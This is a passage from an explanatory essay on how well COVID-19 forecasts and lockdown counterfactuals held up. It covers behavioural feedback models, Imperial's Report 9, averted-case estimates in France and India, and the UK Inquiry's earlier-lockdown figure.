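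Even 1 million deaths was far too high. India had officially recorded about 65,000 by the end of August, and unrecorded deaths are unlikely to close a 15-fold gap. The error probably came from the assumption that 2% of infections are fatal. At that rate, 1 million deaths imply about 50 million infections, but the national antibody survey that autumn found antibodies in 6.6% of the population, which implies nearly 90 million. So the projection had roughly suitable rules and possibly too few infections, and it still overestimated deaths because of a fatality rate unrelated to policy.

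The third scenario also shows that rules and testing can't always be treated as separate unknowns. Its local lockdowns depended on positive tests, so a forecaster who misjudged testing would also misjudge when the rules changed. The model assumed that Kerala detected 40% of its infections and West Bengal 2.6%. Kerala would therefore lock down when 0.025% of its people had been infected, and West Bengal only at about 0.4%. In the model, the measures barely slowed the spread in West Bengal, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its low testing rate.

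### When the government publishes its plans

England's reopening in 2021 is close to a case where forecasters knew the rules in advance. The government lifted its third lockdown in a series of steps and consulted modellers before each one. Only the last step's date changed much, from 21 June to 19 July. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) looked back at the projections their group at the University of Warwick had made for the government, mainly of hospital admissions.

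Admissions up to September 2021 generally stayed within the 95% intervals. The intervals for the February projections were wide, and four mistakes partly cancelled out. The model left out the Delta variant, which had not yet reached England and later raised the reproduction number by an estimated 67%, and it overestimated the speed of vaccination. Both mistakes made the projections too low. The model also underestimated how well vaccines protected people and how cautious people would be after the final step, which made the projections too high. The rules were largely settled, and Keeling and colleagues name vaccine protection against new variants and people's behaviour as the greatest uncertainties.

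A new variant can make a long projection wrong even if the projection anticipates the rules correctly. Howerton and colleagues examined 14 public rounds of projections by the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, each covering 12 to 52 weeks. In seven of them, a variant the scenarios did not anticipate became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. India's SUTRA forecast of April 2021 went wrong much sooner, when the second wave spread to people the model had assumed the virus would not reach.

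Three of the American rounds included scenarios about restrictions and similar measures, so they might also have shown how much the rules mattered. Howerton and colleagues could assess whether the scenarios had bracketed what happened for vaccination coverage and the properties of variants, but not for these measures.

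## What happens when people react to the epidemic?

Official rules account for only part of the change in how often people meet. When hospitals fill up, many people stay at home before anyone orders them to, and they go out again when the danger seems to pass. Governments react to the same danger by tightening and loosening the rules. This loop is called behavioural feedback. A model with a constant transmission rate β omits this feedback, and a model in which β changes only when new rules take effect omits the voluntary part.

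### From danger to caution and back

When infections rise, reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths follow over the next few weeks. People then cancel visits, work from home and wear masks, which lowers β and therefore Rt. They keep cutting contacts while Rt is above 1 because the danger is still growing. Once Rt falls below 1, the danger fades, people resume contacts and Rt rises again. This feedback pushes Rt towards 1, where the number of new infections stays flat.

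A small invented example shows what this does to the epidemic curve. Suppose that R0 is 3.4, that each infection takes a week to cause the next ones, and that people react to the number of new infections per week as follows:

Rt = 3.4 / (1 + infections/1,000)

The table starts with 100 infections a week in a country of 10 million. People have halved their contacts at 1,000 infections a week, and Rt reaches 1 at 2,400. In the first version people react to this week's infections, and in the second to the number from two weeks earlier.

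| Week | Infections, immediate reaction | Infections, reaction two weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 800 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 2,050 | 8,700 |
| 5 | 2,280 | 14,100 |
| 6 | 2,360 | 10,800 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 850 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 170 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 880 |
| 15 | 2,400 | 11,800 |

With a constant β, infections would multiply by 3.4 every week until susceptible people ran out, peaking once, after about nine weeks, at millions of infections a week. If people react immediately, the epidemic settles on a plateau, but if they react late, it comes in waves about ten weeks apart, because people are still relaxed when infections take off and still frightened after they have fallen. The waves occur even though the rules, the virus and the season stay the same. Immunity has almost no effect, since 2,400 infections a week would reach only about 1.2% of the country in a year.

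Feedback also changes how forecast errors grow. In the early phase of a plain SIR model, a forecaster who starts with twice the true number of infections will still forecast twice the true number months later. If people react immediately, starting from 200 infections instead of 100 leads to the same 2,400 by week 8. If they react late, the same mistake shifts the dates of the waves. So feedback can make the general level of an epidemic easier to forecast than the date of its next peak.

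### Relations that hold until the policy changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised how his colleagues used statistical models to advise governments. The models were fitted to people's behaviour under past policies, but people adapt when policy changes, so the fitted relations could fail when a government used them to choose a new policy. A β fitted before a lockdown has the same problem, because it depends partly on how often people met while the epidemic still seemed remote.

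Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, likewise expect forecasts that learn from past data to fail when a government announces a lockdown. They compared neural networks with an SEIR model in which compliance rises with perceived risk. When policy shifted, the neural networks' performance worsened by 1,142% and the SEIR model's by 53%. Their real data came from a cruise ship, a school influenza outbreak and COVID-19 surveillance in school districts, so the result may not carry over to a national lockdown.

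One answer to Lucas is to model how people react to the epidemic. Vincenzo Capasso and Gabriella Serio did this for the SIR model in the 1970s by making transmission depend on the number of people infected. *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling* (Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano, 2025) reviews the many versions that followed. In some, new infections level off as the number of infected people grows. In others, they eventually fall because people become frightened enough to avoid almost everyone. Proverbio and colleagues warn that β in these models still combines the effects of caution, new variants and government rules, so a good fit does not show which of them changed.

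People's reaction may also change over time. An earlier paper by the same team, *Data informed epidemiological-behavioural modelling* (2024), used a Facebook survey on mask wearing in Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom from May 2021 to June 2022. Mask wearing closely followed the official mask rules. It followed case numbers mainly at the end of the period, after governments had lifted the strictest measures, when people may also have grown tired of precautions. A formula that links behaviour directly to danger can still work under such conditions, but only if governments respond to danger fairly consistently.

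Early in a pandemic, forecasters also have the least information about how people are reacting, even though they need it most then. *Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models* found that estimates of the behavioural parameters were biased at this stage in simulated epidemics.

### Deaths up to 20 weeks ahead

The largest study of whether feedback improves long forecasts is about deaths, not reported cases. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) analyzes 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, made with 61 models and submitted to the US Forecast Hub between April 2020 and March 2021. They covered the whole country and individual states and territories, from 1 to 20 weeks ahead. On average, the error grew by about 8% with each extra week. At that rate, the error 20 weeks ahead is a little over four times the error one week ahead.

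When the models were grouped by type and their errors compared for the same place, date and horizon, statistical models and ensembles beat ordinary compartmental models up to about four weeks ahead. Beyond four to five weeks, ordinary compartmental models did better. Compartmental models whose state was reset before forecasting did best, on average, at every horizon. To reset a model, the modellers changed its numbers of exposed and infected people to the levels implied by the latest data, instead of keeping the simulated values.

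This fits the finding that the type of model made little difference to case forecasts in the US and European hubs, since those forecasts looked at most four weeks ahead. But the evidence that resetting helps comes from only about six modelling groups (9%), and Rahmandad and colleagues accept that resetting may simply be a mark of more sophisticated teams.

They found only one model in the hub that generated the reaction to the epidemic within the model. It came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and in its main scenario it switched restrictions on when projected deaths passed 8 per million people a day. To test feedback directly, they built their own model, SEIRb, which is an SEIR model with a changing transmission rate:

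β = β0 × w / (1 + αf)^k

Here β0 is the transmission rate without any reaction, w adjusts for the weather, and f is the perceived risk, a delayed average of recent deaths per person. The numbers α and k set how strongly people react. Perceived risk has separate delays for rising and falling deaths, so that people and governments can become more cautious faster than they relax. The formula covers voluntary caution and official rules together, so a forecaster does not have to predict the next lockdown.

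With nearly everyone susceptible and w at 1, Rt is R0/(1 + αf)^k. It equals 1 when

f = (R0^(1/k) − 1)/α

In this model, the epidemic levels off at a lower death rate when people react more strongly. That rate depends on both the virus and how many deaths people tolerate.

Rahmandad and colleagues fitted SEIRb separately to each of 53 states and territories on 46 dates, using only the deaths and cases known by then, and forecast 20 weeks ahead from each fit. SEIRb beat the median of all the models, including those from the hub, and beyond five weeks it ranked second among individual models. Without the feedback, the SEIR model did clearly worse than the median and most of the hub's models. Resetting the state improved forecasts up to about eight weeks ahead, and the weather term helped more at longer horizons.

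This feedback also explains why so many teams failed to beat a forecast of no change. If people's reactions keep pulling Rt back towards 1, next month's deaths will often be close to this week's, so a no-change forecast can do well without any epidemiology. A compartmental model that holds Rt above 1 leaves out this feedback, which is why such models projected far too many deaths when forecasting months ahead.

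Castro and colleagues argue that nobody can forecast precisely when an epidemic will turn. Rahmandad and colleagues cite this argument and respond that good death forecasts stayed informative for 20 weeks. Both can be true, because feedback limits how far an epidemic can drift from its plateau, and a forecast can be better than a flat line without getting the date of a peak right. Even the best models' advantage over a flat-line forecast stopped growing after 12 weeks.

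SEIRb's developers built it after the fact, so unlike the hub's teams, they already knew that the epidemic would come in waves. They say this hindsight may have helped them. The states' epidemics also rose and fell together, so the roughly 46,000 comparisons amount to far fewer independent tests. The forecasts end in March 2021, before the Delta wave, and the model does not include vaccines or variants. It also does not forecast cases. Rahmandad and colleagues expect that forecasting cases would need a more complex model, because the share of infections that tests detect varies between places and over time.

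### Three ways to include the reaction

SEIRb ties behaviour to deaths, but a modeller could also measure behaviour, for example with mobility data. In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) compared both approaches on weekly deaths in the first wave. They studied eight cities, including London, New York, Jakarta and Bogotá, and the South African province of Gauteng. Their three models share an age-structured SEIR core. Every week they refitted each model and forecast the next four weeks.

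| Model | How the reaction enters | Median WIS relative to no change | Forecasts better than no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | Susceptible people join a cautious group when deaths rise and leave it later | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Mobility data | Google's phone data scale everyone's contacts | 0.67 | 60% |
| Direct formula | Transmission falls as recent and total deaths rise | 0.83 | 58% |

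The mobility model assumes that contacts vary with the square of the number of trips, because both people in a contact have to be out. Halving trips therefore cuts contacts to a quarter. Its forecasts hold mobility at the last observed value, so they can't account for how people react next. The model with a cautious group needs no mobility data, and its contacts can change during the forecast period.

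The mobility model had the best (lowest) median score in six of the nine places and the cautious-group model in the other three, although in three of the six the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In Bogotá the mobility model did significantly worse than a forecast of no change. People there had already cut their trips in March and April 2020, when governments around the world declared emergencies, but cases and deaths rose afterwards. The drop in trips led the model to put Rt below 1 too early.

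Models that produce similar curves can also give different estimates of the underlying epidemic. For Santiago de Chile, R0 was 4.20 in the mobility model and 1.87 and 1.77 in the other two. In *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models with and without behavioral feedback to first-wave deaths in 20 US locations. They conclude that assuming constant contacts leads to wrong estimates of transmissibility and the final size of the epidemic. The Italian forecast with a susceptible population of 23,000 is an extreme case.

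Gozzi and colleagues used death counts that had since been revised, so their scores are probably better than a forecaster could have achieved in 2020. They also tested the models only on first waves, when most people were reacting for the first time.

### Second waves in five places

Predicting a second wave is a harder test, because the model is fitted only to the first. In *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread*, Oveson, Girvan and Gumel (2025) tried this for New York City, using hospitalisations instead of reported cases. Their model divides New Yorkers into a cautious group and a risk-tolerant group, and people can influence each other to switch groups. Each group multiplies its contacts by e^(−aH), where H is the share of the city's population in hospital with COVID-19. The fitted value of a is 8,000 for the cautious group and 2,800 for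 the risk-tolerant group. When one New Yorker in 10,000 is in hospital with COVID-19, cautious people cut their contacts by 55% and risk-tolerant people by 24%.

They fitted this model, and a version without any reaction, to the data up to 28 July 2020. Both matched the first wave. They then ran both to 25 March 2021, near the end of the second wave. On that day the version without the reaction was 104% too high, while the full model was within 10%.

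This is probably not a true forecast, although it looks like a strong result for feedback. Both versions include a parameter for the strength of the restrictions from 25 August 2020 onwards. Data that stop on 28 July contain no information about that parameter, yet the paper gives it a narrow 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.34. The fit therefore seems to have used some data from the second wave. Another fitted parameter implies that the April and May lockdown cut transmission by 99.9%, which is impossible in a city where families lived together and essential staff went to work.

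Comparing the two versions is still somewhat useful, since both had the same advantage. For the period after August, the full model has the higher reproduction number before any reaction, 1.54 against 1.34, but it ends with fewer patients because people cut their contacts as the hospitals fill up.

In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) forecast infections in Texas, Arizona, California and Colorado during the first year of the pandemic. They inferred infections from hospital data, assuming that 7% of infected people are hospitalised about nine days later. In their model, a share x of the population keeps its distance, and the transmission rate β is multiplied by 1 − x. This share grows while keeping distance has a higher payoff than ignoring the advice, and the payoffs depend on how many people are infected.

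Four numbers describe these payoffs, and the team estimated them from the past curve. These numbers also determine the shape of the epidemic. The model produces a single high peak if a person surrounded by people who ignore the advice is no better off following it, even when infection is common. If that person is better off following it when infection is common, the model produces repeated, lower waves.

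The table gives the typical error of this model divided by that of a seasonal SEIR model in which people do not react to the epidemic, after fitting to 120 days of data. A ratio below 1 means the model with feedback had the smaller typical error.

| State | 60 days ahead | 90 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Arizona | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| California | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Colorado | 0.95 | 1.06 |

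In Colorado the seasonal change in transmission was enough to produce a new wave, so feedback added nothing. In the other three states the SEIR model forecast a rapid decline and missed the resurgence. However, the SEIR model is a weak baseline because it takes its transmission rates from the literature and includes no reduction in contacts, voluntary or ordered. A forecast of no change would have been harder to beat.

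The forecasts usually tracked infections for 60 to 90 days. After that, California's 95% intervals missed both the timing and the height of the second peak. Hong and colleagues suggest this was because counties in California followed different policies, while the model uses a single reaction for the whole state. For Arizona, the model predicted the height of the peak correctly but placed it slightly too early. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the disease, such as the infectious period, but not the chance that people will start to react differently, so they were likely to be too narrow.

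The forecast also depended on the amount of past data. With 90 days of data, the estimated payoffs for California implied a single peak, and with 120 days they implied a series of shrinking waves.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People react to forecasts as well as to deaths, and if everyone takes precautions, the epidemic changes. Weather forecasting is different, as Alessandro Vespignani, one of the researchers behind the nine-place comparison, told Northeastern Global News (2025): "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway."

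Suppose that a country would reach 100,000 cases a day if nobody published a forecast, and that frightened people prevent 2,500 cases for every 10,000 in a published forecast. A forecast of 100,000 then leads to 75,000 cases and looks a third too high, although the modeller was right about what would have happened without it. A forecast of 80,000 would come true, because it would lead people to prevent 20,000 cases. To find that number, a forecaster would need to know how strongly the public responds to forecasts, which is much harder to estimate than its response to deaths. A reassuring forecast can turn out too low if people relax when they hear it.

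England's reopening in July 2021 looks like an example of this. On 12 July, the health secretary, Sajid Javid, confirmed that the government would lift the remaining restrictions a week later and told Parliament that cases could reach 100,000 a day that summer, The BMJ reported. On 18 July, Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the BBC that 100,000 was "almost inevitable" and that 200,000 was possible but much less certain, according to The Spectator Australia. Modellers had also warned ministers of more than a million infections a week, according to The National's *UK modellers raised fears of 1 million Covid-19 cases a week* (2021). That figure includes unreported infections, so it is closer to the 100,000 daily cases than it looks.

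These numbers were plausible given recent growth. England's weekly case rate had risen twelvefold between 13 June and 19 July, doubling about every ten days. The UK reported 54,674 cases on 17 July, and at the same pace daily cases would have passed 100,000 on 26 July. Instead, the 17 July count was the peak. On 26 July the UK reported 24,950 cases, down from more than 42,000 the previous Monday, and The Independent described scientists as pleased but a bit surprised.

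The warnings can hardly have caused the fall. Most people reported as cases on 17 July had caught the virus several days to a week earlier, so Javid's speech on 12 July came at about the time infections were starting to fall, and Ferguson's interview came after the peak. The reopening on 19 July was also too late to explain the peak. Earlier worry about the Delta variant may have played a part. Keeling and colleagues estimate from the epidemic data that people in England became more careful in June, just after legal restrictions were eased.

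Explanations offered at the time for the fall in UK cases included warm weather, school holidays, the end of the Euro 2020 football championship and continued caution, according to The New Daily (2021). The National added that some people may have avoided tests so they wouldn't have to isolate. New Statesman's *Why are UK Covid-19 cases falling?* (2021) described a drop in testing as an unlikely cause, based on the share of tests that came back positive, and pointed to immunity and more people isolating.

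The evidence is strongest for football. The tournament ran from 11 June to 11 July, and England played in the final. The match dates did not depend on the epidemic, and more men than women gathered to watch, so Dehning, Mohr and colleagues (2023) could estimate the tournament's effect from the timing of cases and the surplus of men among them. In *Impact of the Euro 2020 championship on the spread of COVID-19*, they attribute about 840,000 cases in 12 countries to the tournament, with a 95% interval of 390,000 to 1.26 million. The effect was largest in England, where these cases amounted to as much as 1% of the population. An average match raised the reproduction number by 0.46 for a day, and Scotland's match against England raised it by about 3.5 in Scotland. This extra transmission stopped when the matches ended, so cases could fall without anyone becoming more careful than before the tournament.

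Isolation worked more like the feedback in the models. The National Health Service's phone app told people to isolate if they had been near someone who tested positive. Alerts increased as cases and contacts rose, and in late July the British press called the result a "pingdemic". Keeling and colleagues credit the pingdemic with a massive, rapid decline in infections. They say the pingdemic subsided only when the app was changed to look back two days instead of five for contacts of people without symptoms.

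Immunity also slowed the virus, but it cannot have been the only cause. In late July, NIESR's *After the Euros Spike, Herd Immunity May be in Sight* used a time-series model to forecast falling cases in every English region, and suggested that enough people were now immune. If immunity alone had ended the wave, hospital admissions should have kept falling, but they stayed on a high plateau for about four months.

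Keeling and colleagues' model had projected a single broad wave of admissions in June. They had expected people to resume their contacts in steps as the law allowed, but people had cut contacts quickly when restrictions came in and resumed them slowly when the government lifted them. By July they ran seven versions of how behaviour might change after the reopening, and none included the jump in mixing during the football or the sudden drop afterwards. They think a fine balance between immunity, its gradual loss and changes in mixing kept admissions on a plateau. When Omicron arrived in December 2021, people in England again changed their behaviour markedly over Christmas and the New Year without a new law requiring it.

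## Is a projection wrong if the policy it assumed never happened?

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published the best-known projection of the pandemic on 16 March 2020 in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour. A week later the British government ordered a lockdown. Because the epidemic they described never took place, no death count can confirm or refute the 510,000 figure.

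### What Report 9 projected

The Imperial College London team simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces instead of using a compartmental model. They projected deaths and hospital beds, not reported cases. The main inputs are familiar from SIR models: an R0 of 2.4, an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, and a fatality rate of 0.9% of all infections. Without measures, the simulated virus infects 81% of the population, compared with 88% in a plain SIR model with the same R0. Demand for intensive care peaks at 180,000 beds, but Britain could provide only about 5,000.

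Ferguson and colleagues then compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, by isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 apart from others for a few months. Even with mitigation, Ferguson and colleagues projected about 250,000 deaths and at least eight times more patients than beds. Suppression aims to push Rt below 1 with measures that apply to everyone. In these scenarios, social distancing (and school closure, where used) starts when weekly intensive care cases pass a trigger and stops when they fall to a quarter of it. The ranges below cover triggers from 60 to 400 cases a week.

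| R0 | Deaths in two years, no measures | With isolation, household quarantine and distancing for all | With school and university closures as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

Without measures, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases projected deaths by a third, because the virus already reaches most people at the lower value. With measures, the same change increases deaths by roughly a factor of two or more. The famous projection without measures was therefore much less sensitive to R0 than the projections a government would need to plan a lockdown.

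### What could count against it

If half a million people had died, the modellers would have been right. Far fewer died in the first wave, but a defender can say that the lockdown prevented the other deaths. Because both outcomes fit the projection, it seems impossible to refute. Das's use of a pre-lockdown trend to judge India's lockdown has the same weakness.

Subtracting actual deaths from the projected 510,000 doesn't give the number of lives the lockdown saved. Ferguson and colleagues called the absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour "unlikely", and thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour significantly without government orders. The difference therefore also includes any deaths that voluntary changes would have prevented.

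*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), by Simon Wood of the University of Edinburgh and colleagues, argues that official British presentations tended to overplay the risk from the virus and underplay the risks of the response. It also criticises the epidemic models for neglecting most differences between individuals. Differences in susceptibility reduce the final size of an epidemic, because the people most likely to catch a virus tend to catch it early and those who remain are harder to infect. Report 9 let infectiousness vary between people, but that has little effect on the final size of a large epidemic.

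Several parts of the projection can be tested, even though the total can't. The fatality rate was about right. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a later study from the same college, estimates that 1.00% (0.85–1.21%) of infections in England were fatal at the start of the first wave and 0.79% by its end.

Early growth in Report 9's model was too slow. The later study estimates R0 at 2.8 (2.5–3.3), above the highest value in Report 9. With Report 9's inputs, infections double roughly every four to five days. Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases in England grew by a factor of 1.21 a day before distancing took effect, doubling every 3.6 days. Wider testing could explain some of that gap, but they used only tests from hospitals and public laboratories, where they considered the criteria and capacity relatively stable.

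Report 9 also projected that intensive care demand would peak about three weeks after the government introduced all four measures. In slides for a talk on their paper, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) note that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April. That was 18 days after the lockdown and 25 days after the government first asked people to keep their distance, so three weeks was a good estimate. Policymakers had apparently expected a later peak. Wood and colleagues quote evidence from Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, that mentions 15–20 April, and complain that nobody remarked on the discrepancy. A peak earlier than expected could mean that transmission had begun to fall before the lockdown.

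The warning that infections would rebound when measures ended also held up. England eased its restrictions over the summer, and by mid-August Rt was above 1 in every region.

The scenarios closest to what happened did worse. With all four measures in place, Report 9 projected at most 48,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, but England alone had reported more than 66,000 by 2 December 2020. That scenario, however, had distancing in force at least three quarters of the time, while England spent about 30% of the days from 23 March to 2 December under lockdown, with looser rules in between. Even the nearest scenario differs too much from what the government did to provide a clean test.

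Even if the true peak without measures had been a fifth of the projected one, Britain would have needed seven times more intensive care beds than it had. The case for acting therefore holds even if the 510,000 figure was far off, but errors of that size matter more when choosing how strict the measures should be and how long they should last.

### Cases averted

Governments and researchers soon began subtracting reported cases from the number projected without a lockdown, and publishing the difference as the cases the lockdown had "averted". Because one of the two numbers is measured, the result looks more reliable than it is.

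In *Non-integer (or fractional) power model*, Oustaloup, Levron and colleagues (2021) fitted a curve to France's total confirmed cases from 1 to 16 March 2020, the day before the lockdown. They used a power law, A + Bt^m, rather than an SIR model, with t in days and a fitted m of 2.92. Extended to 10 May, the curve gives 492,274 cases, while France had confirmed 139,063 by then. They take the gap as evidence that the lockdown worked, but say that nobody can verify the prediction and that 16 days of data are not much to base a 55-day forecast on.

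The estimate of cases averted depends on the curve. A power law's daily growth rate falls even without lockdown or immunity, and this one's falls from about 18% in mid-March to 4% in May. If cases had kept growing at the mid-March rate, the total would have reached tens of millions. The estimate depends on the data too. Oustaloup and colleagues also fitted the curve to cases up to 1 April and got an m of 3.25. Extended to 10 May, that version gives about 750,000 cases, which raises the number averted from 353,000 to 611,000. The added days fall within the lockdown, but the team found that its first effects took about ten days to appear.

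The same type of curve did fairly well when they could check it. Fitted to nine days of cases under lockdown, from 29 March to 6 April, it forecast the total on 10 May with an error of 6.9%. Its forecast of new cases after 6 April was about 16% too high, which is still good for 34 days ahead. But like other forecasts made well into a lockdown, it provides little information about an epidemic without one.

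India's estimates differed much more. At the 22 May 2020 briefing where V.K. Paul apologised for the graph of zero cases, officials presented several estimates of what the lockdown had prevented (IndiaSpend, *Govt says lockdown averted 78,000 deaths*, 2020). A week later, Husain, Das and Ghosh posted *Did the National lockdown lock COVID-19 down in India* (2020), which gives estimates from four variants of the SIR model, but only for Class I cities and towns, which have at least 100,000 inhabitants.

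| Estimate | Area | Cases averted (millions) | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, to 15 May | All India | 1.4–2.9 | 37,000–78,000 |
| Boston Consulting Group | All India | 3.6–7 | 120,000–210,000 |
| Husain and colleagues | Class I cities and towns | 2.4–33.8 | 1,000–10,000 |

The highest of the four SIR estimates is 14 times the lowest, while the top of the government's range is only twice the bottom. Husain and colleagues' estimate is more than ten times the government's maximum, even though it leaves out villages and small towns.

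Their estimates for deaths differ in the opposite direction. The government's figures imply that about 2.7% of the averted cases would have been fatal. Husain and colleagues' figures imply at most 0.4%, which comes from pairing their highest number of deaths with their lowest number of cases. The two may have defined a case differently, one counting something close to reported cases and the other something closer to infections. Husain and colleagues concluded that three of the four models showed only a modest effect on the spread, and warned that low testing could make any analysis of official data misleading.

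The range is so wide because small differences in the assumed doubling time produce large differences in the number of cases averted. India had 536 cases on 24 March and about 82,000 on 15 May. For the lockdown to have averted 1.4 million cases by then, cases would have had to double every 4.5 days without it. The doubling time would be 4.2 days for 2.9 million cases averted and 3.8 days for 7 million. Das's first SIR run, in which cases double every 6.4 days, gives only about 70,000 averted. A few weeks of early counts, taken while India was rapidly expanding testing, can't determine the doubling time to within half a day. The government's range therefore greatly understates the uncertainty.

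### England, one week earlier

A smaller change of policy should be easier to estimate, because the model has to depart from the data by only a few days. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry relied on such an estimate. Its November 2025 announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, states that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The executive summary put this more strongly, with the words "modelling has established".

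The estimate that an earlier lockdown would have prevented 23,000 deaths comes from the Imperial study, which found 48,600 first-wave deaths in the model and 25,600 with an earlier lockdown. The 95% interval around the second figure is 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have prevented anywhere between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. That interval covers uncertainty within the model, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. The estimate also covers only the first wave. According to the study, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which the government could then have avoided by moving its autumn measures forward.

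Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible" that one extra week could halve deaths, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. But an average over many lockdowns, some of them imposed after most of the growth was over, doesn't show how many deaths a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented while cases were doubling every few days. Still, if legal orders add little to what people do voluntarily, moving only the order forward would save few lives.

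In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of 19 February 2026, Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, reported that Ferguson had confirmed that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The published study had not spelled this out. Humpherson also wrote that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the result, but stressed that the regulator was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions.

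Arnold and colleagues' growth factors give a rough idea of how much the distinction matters. They moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown earlier and found 74% fewer confirmed cases. If only the lockdown had moved, and had worked just as well, the reduction would have been about 40%. It is smaller because the week of fastest growth, before 16 March, would still have happened. If the Imperial estimate shrank in the same proportion, the 23,000 would fall to between 12,000 and 13,000, though a model with different growth rates could give a different answer.

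In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" had been "too definitive". He pointed out that the main report says "estimated" and "could have", and that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. He said the published study had not made the role of the voluntary measures clear, and that Ferguson's confirmation did not change the position. This is a reasonable defence of the general conclusion, because every estimate of an earlier response finds fewer deaths. Arnold and colleagues found about 34,000 fewer by 1 June, and they cite two compartmental models that gave 28,000 and 30,000. But it doesn't justify the specific figure, which is the answer to a different question from the one in the summary.

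### Scoring assumptions and models separately

The Inquiry's problem arose partly because readers were not shown the scenario behind the number. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, by contrast, published its assumptions in advance. For each round, its organisers and public health officials agreed on a set of scenarios, usually four, that combined two levels of one uncertainty with two of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams, most of them using compartmental models, then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario.

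Howerton and colleagues checked the assumptions before they scored the projections. They asked whether the real value of each uncertain quantity fell between the two levels the scenarios assumed. The 14 public rounds had 28 such pairs of levels, and suitable data existed for 19. The real value fell between the levels for 14 of those 19. In one summer 2021 round, both scenarios assumed too little vaccination, and in a round from late 2022 both assumed too much. The test was fairly generous, since weekly vaccination rates had to lie within the range for only half of the weeks, and levels set far enough apart would contain almost any real value.

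To separate the effects of wrong assumptions from those of poor modelling, one evaluation of US projections excluded all weeks after an unforeseen variant had come to cause more than half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, it used the scenario closest to what had happened, or two scenarios if the data didn't clearly favour one. Errors in this subset should come mainly from the models.

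The hub's ensemble did better there than a forecast of no change from the starting level. Its weighted interval score was 46% better for cases, 39% better for hospital admissions and 58% better for deaths. Its 95% intervals for cases contained the outcome only 79% of the time, but the typical individual model's intervals did so only 40% of the time.

The hub combined its models in a way that counted disagreement between them as uncertainty. It averaged their probabilities after trimming the extremes. Suppose one model's 95% interval is 900 to 1,100 cases and another's is 2,900 to 3,100. Averaging the probabilities, without trimming, puts half the probability near 1,000 and half near 3,000, so the combined interval runs from about 900 to 3,100. Averaging the ends of the intervals would instead give 1,900 to 2,100, a narrow range to which both models assign almost no probability.

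The two kinds of error were not cleanly separated. If the models were well calibrated, the scenario closest to reality should have scored best once the weeks after events overtook its assumptions were excluded. That happened in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the rest, a projection with worse assumptions, or one that included those later weeks, did better, so the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with corrected assumptions would be a better test. Mao and colleagues did this for France's second lockdown, and much of the error remained.

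A projection can miss even when one of its main assumptions is right. In the rounds before the Delta wave of 2021, the scenarios had the variant's transmissibility about right, but the ensemble missed both the timing and the size of the wave, and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues attribute this to several factors the scenarios misspecified or left out, including how quickly vaccine protection faded and how people behaved when cases were low in early summer. For the first Omicron wave, the assumptions were right and the projections followed cases closely for three months. Modellers had good early data from South Africa, behaviour was relatively stable, and the variant spread so easily among people with immunity that other differences mattered less. The 72-place study likewise found that correct assumptions about the rules helped, but actual cases still fell outside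 the range of half of the projections.

### What a user gains and loses

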